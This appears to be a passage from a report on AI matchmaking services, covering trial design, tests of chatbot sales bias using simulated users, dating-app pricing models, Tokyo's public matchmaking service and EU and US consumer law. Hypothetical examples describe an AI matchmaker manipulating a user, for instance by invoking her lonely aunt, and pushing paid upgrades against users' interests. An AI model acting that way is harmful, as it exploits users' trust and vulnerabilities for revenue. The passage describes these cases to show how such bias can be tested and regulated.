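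Companies that allow access usually set conditions. The dating app in Yu's experiment funded the research and insisted on anonymity. It also kept its normal rates of likes and matches confidential, so Yu could publish only the percentage changes. Outsiders can't tell from these whether a 2% fall in matches means one lost match a week or one a year. Companies have good reasons to protect their users' privacy, but average rates don't reveal anything about an individual. Researchers could work on the sensitive records inside a secure system and take out only totals. They rarely need recordings of the interviews, which describe former partners who never agreed to take part.

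Even full access to the app's data wouldn't show what happened to people after they left, so researchers have to follow up on fixed dates with everyone who started the trial, whether or not they still use the app.

Many won't reply. Suppose 60% do, and 8% of those are in a new relationship. The true figure for everyone could then be anywhere from 4.8%, if none of the others are, to 44.8%, if all of them are. It is probably much closer to 4.8%, but the range is too wide to ignore in a trial designed to detect a difference of one percentage point. The researchers could phone a random tenth of the people who didn't reply and pay them for five minutes of their time. If 4% of those people were in a new relationship, the best estimate for everyone would be 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 4%, or 6.4%. The researchers should do this in both groups of the trial, because people who are happy with a new partner may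 be more willing to reply, or too busy to.

### When a sale conflicts with the user's interest

A conversational matchmaker also needs tests of what it says. Testers rarely know whom a real user should have met, but they can write a script for an invented user, so that they know what would help, and have another language model play the part. Here are four possible scripts.

| What the simulated user says | What would help | What would earn money |
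|---|---|---|
| She has had five bad dates and wants the summer off | Explaining how to pause her account | Offering a cheap extra month |
| He has met someone at work and wants to cancel | Cancelling | Suggesting that he keep his options open |
| She can afford one date this month and prefers the man who is away until Friday | Waiting until Friday | Booking someone else tonight |
| He gets no matches, and his only photo is blurred | Telling him to change the photo | Selling him the premium tier |

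The testers should run each script many times on both the finished product, with its real instructions and memory, and a copy that is told in its instructions that the company earns nothing from the sale. People who don't know which version they are reading should judge the transcripts. Suppose the real version recommends paying in 70 of 200 conversations and the copy does so in 30 of 200. That 20-percentage-point gap is far larger than chance would produce, and the user's situation can't explain it because it was the same in both.

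These tests are easy to get wrong. When Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in which chatbots recommended expensive sponsored flights, they found three silent errors in their own software. Each had shifted a result by tens of percentage points. So testers should publish their code and transcripts, and read many of the conversations themselves.

Simulated users are also unreliable judges of how satisfied a real person would be. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) looks at simulators in which a trait meant to control only how long a user browses also changed what the user liked, which distorted the satisfaction scores. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated users is really an observational study. A change in the chatbot may also change what kind of person the model is playing. If a pushier matchmaker led the model to play a more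 easy-going Nora, the testers would be comparing two Noras as well as two matchmakers. They should therefore score what the matchmaker does, such as whether it explained how to pause, and ask real people about satisfaction.

### A protocol

A company could combine these methods when replacing software that maximises the number of dates with software that tries to predict which couples will still be together in six months.

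1. Run the conversational tests on both versions, and fix any that push sales against the user's interest.
2. Choose 40 cities that exchange few messages with each other. Pair cities of similar size and with similar past results, and toss a coin in each pair to decide which gets the new software.
3. Publish the outcomes, the analysis and the rule for deciding what to do before the trial starts. Sekiya and colleagues registered their study in advance and had approval from a university ethics board.
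4. Tell users in all 40 cities that a trial is under way, and don't give anyone false information.
5. Enrol 2,000 new users per city. Have a university survey them when they join, after six months and after a year, including those who have left, and keep their individual answers from the company.
6. Phone a random sample of the people who don't reply.
7. Report the results for users, candidates and the company separately.

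If 60% reply, the trial will have 24,000 answers in each group. It needs about 17,900, assuming 1,200 answers per city and a correlation of 0.001 between answers from the same city, so it would still have enough if cities differed somewhat more than expected.

The survey can separate people's experiences as users from their experiences as candidates by asking first about introductions the software made at their request, and then about introductions where it suggested them to someone else.

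| Party | Main outcome | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Share in a relationship they are glad of after six months and a year | Loneliness, life satisfaction, second meetings, money and evenings spent |
| Candidates | Share of meetings they wish they had refused | Accuracy of what the software said about them and the other person, unwanted messages, safety reports, share of people who are never introduced to anyone |
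| Company | Revenue per person enrolled, including those who left | Running costs, new users who join because of a couple they know, share who leave with a partner and share who give up |

The results for users and candidates should also show how the least sought-after tenth of people fared, since an average can rise while they get nothing.

Suppose the new software raises the share of users in a relationship after six months from 5% to 6%, and revenue per person falls by 4%. But candidates wish they had refused 30% of their meetings, up from 22%. On a single combined score, this could be a success or a failure, depending on the weights chosen. If the published rule is that candidates must not end up worse off, the company can't launch the software until it finds out why they regret more of their meetings.

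## Which business models and rules would bring the interests together?

A company that announces a rule before a trial can still drop it if acting on the results would cost money. It is more likely to follow the rule if it earns most when its users do well, or if the law requires it to.

### Ways of paying

| How the company earns money | What this rewards | How the company could game it | Whom it excludes |
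|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Long stays | Hold back good candidates | People who need a long search and can't afford one |
| Advertising | Frequent visits | Give people more reasons to open the app | Nobody, though users pay with their time |
| One upfront fee | Sign-ups | Promise a lot, then do little | Anyone without a large sum to spend |
| Fee per introduction | Many introductions | Send unsuitable people | People who need many attempts |
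| Fee per date | Getting two people to say yes | Write flattering descriptions | People who need many attempts |
| Success fee | Couples who last until the fee is due | Accept only people who are easy to match | People who are hard to match |
| Public or charitable funding | Whatever the funder counts | Count couples who would have met anyway | People whose wishes don't fit the funder's aims |

Nora's $30 subscription rewards the company for introducing Ben, who would keep her paying longest. Suppose the company instead charged her nothing until she had been with someone for a year, and then $2,000. It could expect $80 from introducing Ben, $140 from Idris and $300 from Tomas, so it would introduce Tomas.

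A couple could avoid this fee by keeping quiet. If three couples in four did so, the expected income would fall to $20, $35 and $75, and Tomas would still come first. But if the company also kept the subscription, it would favor Ben again, because it needs about $570 per lasting couple to prefer Tomas, and a $2,000 fee paid by one couple in four brings in an average of $500. A success fee also gives the company a reason, in the eleventh month, to persuade an unhappy couple to delay separating.

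Unequal success fees can harm other users. Tomas has time for one introduction, and the women's chances of success add up to slightly more if he meets Lena. If both women pay the same fee, the company sends him to her. If Nora has agreed to pay $3,000 and Lena only $1,000, the company expects $570 from sending him to Nora and $430 from sending him to Lena. It therefore sends him to Nora, and he and Lena lose their better chance.

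Known and Amata charge per date, so they earn nothing by making people wait, but they still earn money from dates that don't lead to a relationship. At $20 a date, someone who finds a partner on the fifth date pays $100, and someone who needs ten dates pays $200. A company could charge only when both people say they want to meet again, but then users could save money by saying no.

In INSEAD Knowledge, professors Wu and Padmanabhan favour commissions, or a large upfront fee where commissions are impractical. Such fees can exclude many people, but so can subscriptions. The League, a dating app that promises exclusivity, charges $299.99 to $2,499.99 a month, according to Groundwork Collaborative.

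### One fee instead of a subscription

In *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms*, Cui and Hamilton (2022) compare subscriptions with a single fee, which they call *contract pricing*. In their model, a monopoly serves people who want a permanent partner. Users find one at a constant rate, and the longer they search, the less a partner is worth to them. Subscribers pay continuously and can stop at any time, while users with a contract pay once and can search until they find someone or run out of candidates.

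Subscribers stay as long as the price is no more than

*v* × *δ*^*t* × *q*,

where *v* is what a partner was worth to them at the start, *δ* is the share of that value left after each month, *t* is the number of months they have searched and *q* is the monthly rate at which they find partners.

Suppose that a partner is worth $1,000 to every user at the start, that this value falls at a rate of 10% a month, that candidates never run out, and that the service costs nothing to run. The table shows the most profitable prices.

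| Monthly rate of finding a partner | Subscription price per month | Revenue per subscriber | Subscribers who find a partner | Contract price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $22 | $148 | 33% | $333 |
| 10% | $50 | $250 | 50% | $500 |
| 20% | $115 | $385 | 67% | $667 |

In this example, everyone who buys a contract keeps searching until they find a partner, because searching costs them nothing more. In reality, people who have paid $500 can still get tired of dating and delete the app.

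In these cases, the subscription earns 44% to 58% of the contract's profit. The share falls as finding a partner gets slower, but Cui and Hamilton prove that it never drops below 1/*e*, or about 37%, regardless of the running costs or how much users differ in what a partner is worth to them. They use this guarantee to explain why subscriptions are so common, since a subscription is much easier to run than a contract and still earns a substantial part of the profit.

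Contracts lead to at least as many users finding partners if running costs are low and matching is slow compared with users' patience. If candidates never run out, matching is slow enough when people find partners no faster than the value of finding one declines, as in the first two rows. Cui and Hamilton think most dating apps meet both conditions, so a switch to contracts would benefit companies and users.

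This conclusion is less secure when the company knows who is likely to suit whom. In one of the paper's examples, half of the candidates have a good chance with the user and the rest have none. A company that sells subscriptions shows the candidates with no chance first and earns 29% more than it would from a contract. Better predictions could therefore make companies less willing to give up subscriptions. The example assumes that users don't notice the order and keep expecting average candidates.

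In the model, a company with a contract shows the best candidates first only because each extra month of service costs it money. But software costs very little to run, so a company that already has Nora's $500 has little reason to hurry. Cui and Hamilton acknowledge that a company paid in advance has no incentive to work for the user unless something forces it to, while a company paid afterwards may struggle to collect. They suggest that governments could use marriage records to show when a fee is due. That would miss couples who never marry and give dating companies another piece of private information.

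The single fee also excludes people who badly want a partner but don't have $500. The model doesn't account for this because it assumes that what people will pay reflects how much they want a partner.

### Tokyo's matchmaking service

Governments can offer introductions without needing to make a profit. Tokyo launched its service, Tokyo Enmusubi, in September 2024 to help raise the birth rate. An official quoted by Fortune (2024) hoped the government's involvement would reassure people hesitant about ordinary dating apps.

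Membership costs 11,000 yen for two years, or about $3 a month. Members answer around 100 questions about their values and other criteria, and AI uses the answers to choose matches, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dating App Created by Japanese Local Government*. Applicants must prove that they are single, document their salary and pass an online interview. The Star's *'Appy marriages* (2026) reports that about 36,000 people had applied and 16,000 were members by the end of June 2026.

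The first two rows below come from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's slides for the governor's press conferences, *知事記者会見* (2025) and its 2026 counterpart. The third row comes from The Star.

| Date | Applications so far | Couples in serious relationships | Marriages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 28,000 | 230 | 106 |
| 20 April 2026 | 34,000 | 660 | 208 |
| 30 June 2026 | 36,000 | 760 | 265 |

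The 265 marriages involve 530 people, or about 1.5% of all applicants. That share will probably rise, since many had joined only recently. But there is no comparison group, and people willing to hand over their salary records and sit an interview might have married soon anyway. The figure for serious relationships is a running total of couples who have stopped seeing other people, so it apparently still includes those who later split up.

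Tokyo also gives 8,888 points, up from 5,000, to couples who marry through the service or its events and have their story published on its website, according to slides from May 2026. A company could offer a similar reward to learn how its introductions turned out, as long as the reward was the same for good and bad outcomes.

A public matchmaking service has no profit motive, but the government has its own aims. Officials who want more births might count a hasty marriage as a success, and the service has nothing to offer people who want a relationship without marriage. Ryall reports in the South China Morning Post that critics think the government should do more about the reasons people avoid marriage and children.

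### What European law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The matchmaker manipulates Nora when it reminds her of her lonely aunt to get her to meet Ben, but one dull evening is probably not significant harm. Regulators would have a better case if the matchmaker had used such manipulation to keep her paying for years.

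Consumer law doesn't require such serious harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already prohibits misleading and aggressive practices by any company that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Telling Nora that Idris can't wait to meet her, when he has only glanced at her profile, would probably count as misleading.

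The Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. But the ban excludes practices that consumer and data-protection law already cover, and it may not apply to a service like Known, which has no public profiles.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in all 27 member states. Its ban on manipulative interfaces would cover every company with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the act entered into force.

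Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. So a company could break the law by misleading Nora into staying on the app, even if she bought nothing.

Companies would also have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as uninterrupted scrolling and some AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Of the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted users to opt in to such features. Either version would change little for a matchmaker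 that proposes one person a week, because the switch wouldn't affect how the software chose that person.

The rules on vulnerable people are more relevant to AI interviews. Domínguez de Olazábal says loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. But the proposal refers to a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and ordinary loneliness may not be grave enough. The proposal would also ban harmful personalised prices when the company is reasonably certain that a customer is vulnerable. A matchmaker may well be certain after a half-hour interview about someone's divorce. But companies wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out whether a customer is vulnerable, so they could avoid knowing by not asking.

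*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes rules that would make subscriptions easier to leave. Companies would need a user's active agreement before turning a free trial into a paid plan, and they would have to send renewal reminders and let people cancel online in a few clicks.

The proposal also includes rules for AI agents that make contracts on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that users would choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none. If Nora's assistant could buy date tokens or pay a restaurant deposit, she would have to make this choice when she first used the assistant. Because an introduction is not a contract, these rules wouldn't give Tomas any say over whether her assistant could question him.

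In cases that affect consumers across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Match Group, the maximum fine would be about $210 million, 15 times what it paid to settle the FTC's case over Match.com.

### American law and Groundwork's proposals

In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertised that it wanted users to find love and leave, but ranked candidates to keep users subscribed, the FTC might argue that the advertising was deceptive. It would need the company's records to prove it.

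Groundwork Collaborative wants more specific rules, including one-click cancellation. It criticises the Trump administration for failing to enforce the FTC's "click to cancel" rule, though a federal appeals court struck that rule down in July 2025.

Some of its other proposals would directly help users see whose interests an app serves. Companies would have to explain in plain language what affects how often a profile appears, and tell users when they reduce a profile's visibility and why. Nora would learn more if the company also had to disclose what its software maximises.

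Groundwork proposes a full refund within at least 14 days of signing up and a refund for unused time after that. Under these rules, a company could still earn more when its customers stay single, as it does with a subscription. Suppose Nora pays $360 in advance for a year and meets someone after three months. If she gets $270 back, the company earns less than if she had stayed single. If she meets someone in the first two weeks and takes the full refund, it earns nothing. A better rule would protect people who leave because the service is bad and let the company keep a fee it has earned. For example, the company could owe a full refund if it had not made the number of introductions it promised.

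The proposed ban on putting "quality matches" behind a paywall would end Hinge's sale of roses in its current form. It should still allow a message limit that applies equally to everyone.

Groundwork also proposes end-to-end encryption, so that companies cannot read private conversations. This would protect users from leaks and prevent the software from searching their messages for weaknesses. It would also make threats harder to detect, though the recipient could still report them. Encryption can't keep an AI interview secret from the company, because the company's software is taking part. Groundwork's proposal to delete people's data within 30 days after they close an account would do more to protect those interviews, but the company would need to keep reports of violence for longer.

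### A duty of loyalty

Under all these rules, a matchmaker could still choose Ben for Nora because he is the most profitable, provided it described him accurately and let her cancel. A *duty of loyalty* would forbid this. Lawyers and trustees owe such a duty to the people they act for, which means they must not put their own interests first. The argument for extending it to matchmakers is that people tell them intimate things to get help, and can't see how the company uses what they say.

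The matchmaker serves people whose interests can conflict. If it had to do its best for each user, introducing Tomas to either Nora or Lena would break its duty to the other. Under a narrower duty, the company would promise every user not to favour its own revenue over their interests and not to use their secrets against them. It could keep that promise to all three and still choose between the women by a fair rule that it had told them about.

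The company could still charge for its work under this duty, as lawyers do. But it couldn't choose Ben for his effect on subscriptions, or use Nora's fear of ending up like her aunt to sell her another month.

A company could try to defend almost any introduction by claiming it was good for the user, so courts would need to see what the software maximised and which other candidates it considered. Managers also answer to shareholders, who may want them to do whatever earns most within the law. A vague legal duty to users might only lead companies to lengthen their terms of service, but a clear one would settle conflicts between shareholders and users in the users' favour.

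### Objections to more rules

New rules can protect the large companies they are meant to restrain, because compliance takes a bigger share of a small competitor's revenue. If audits and legal advice cost every matchmaker $300,000 a year, they would take almost a third of Amata's likely revenue but less than 0.01% of Match Group's. Dolejš notes that the Digital Fairness Act would apply to companies of every size, and that size would affect only the penalties. Regulators could limit the costly requirements, such as outside audits, to large companies. Rules against lying to users cost little to follow and should apply to every company.

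Defenders of the industry also argue, with some truth, that reputation already disciplines it, because a matchmaker that disappointed everybody would soon have no customers. Bumble lost most of its value as people tired of swiping, and then announced that it would remove the swipe. But reputation helps less when users can't see the problem. Nora never finds out that the software passed over Tomas, so she can't complain about it or warn her friends.

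A law could base matchmakers' reputations on better evidence by requiring large ones to publish what percentage of their users were in a relationship they were glad of a year after joining. But a company could improve that figure by turning away people who are hard to match. One service might accept everybody and have 10% of its users find such a relationship, while another accepts only people who already had a 20% chance and raises it to 21%. The second would look twice as good but may have helped far fewer people. Regulators would have to ask whom each service turned away and what would have happened to its users without it.
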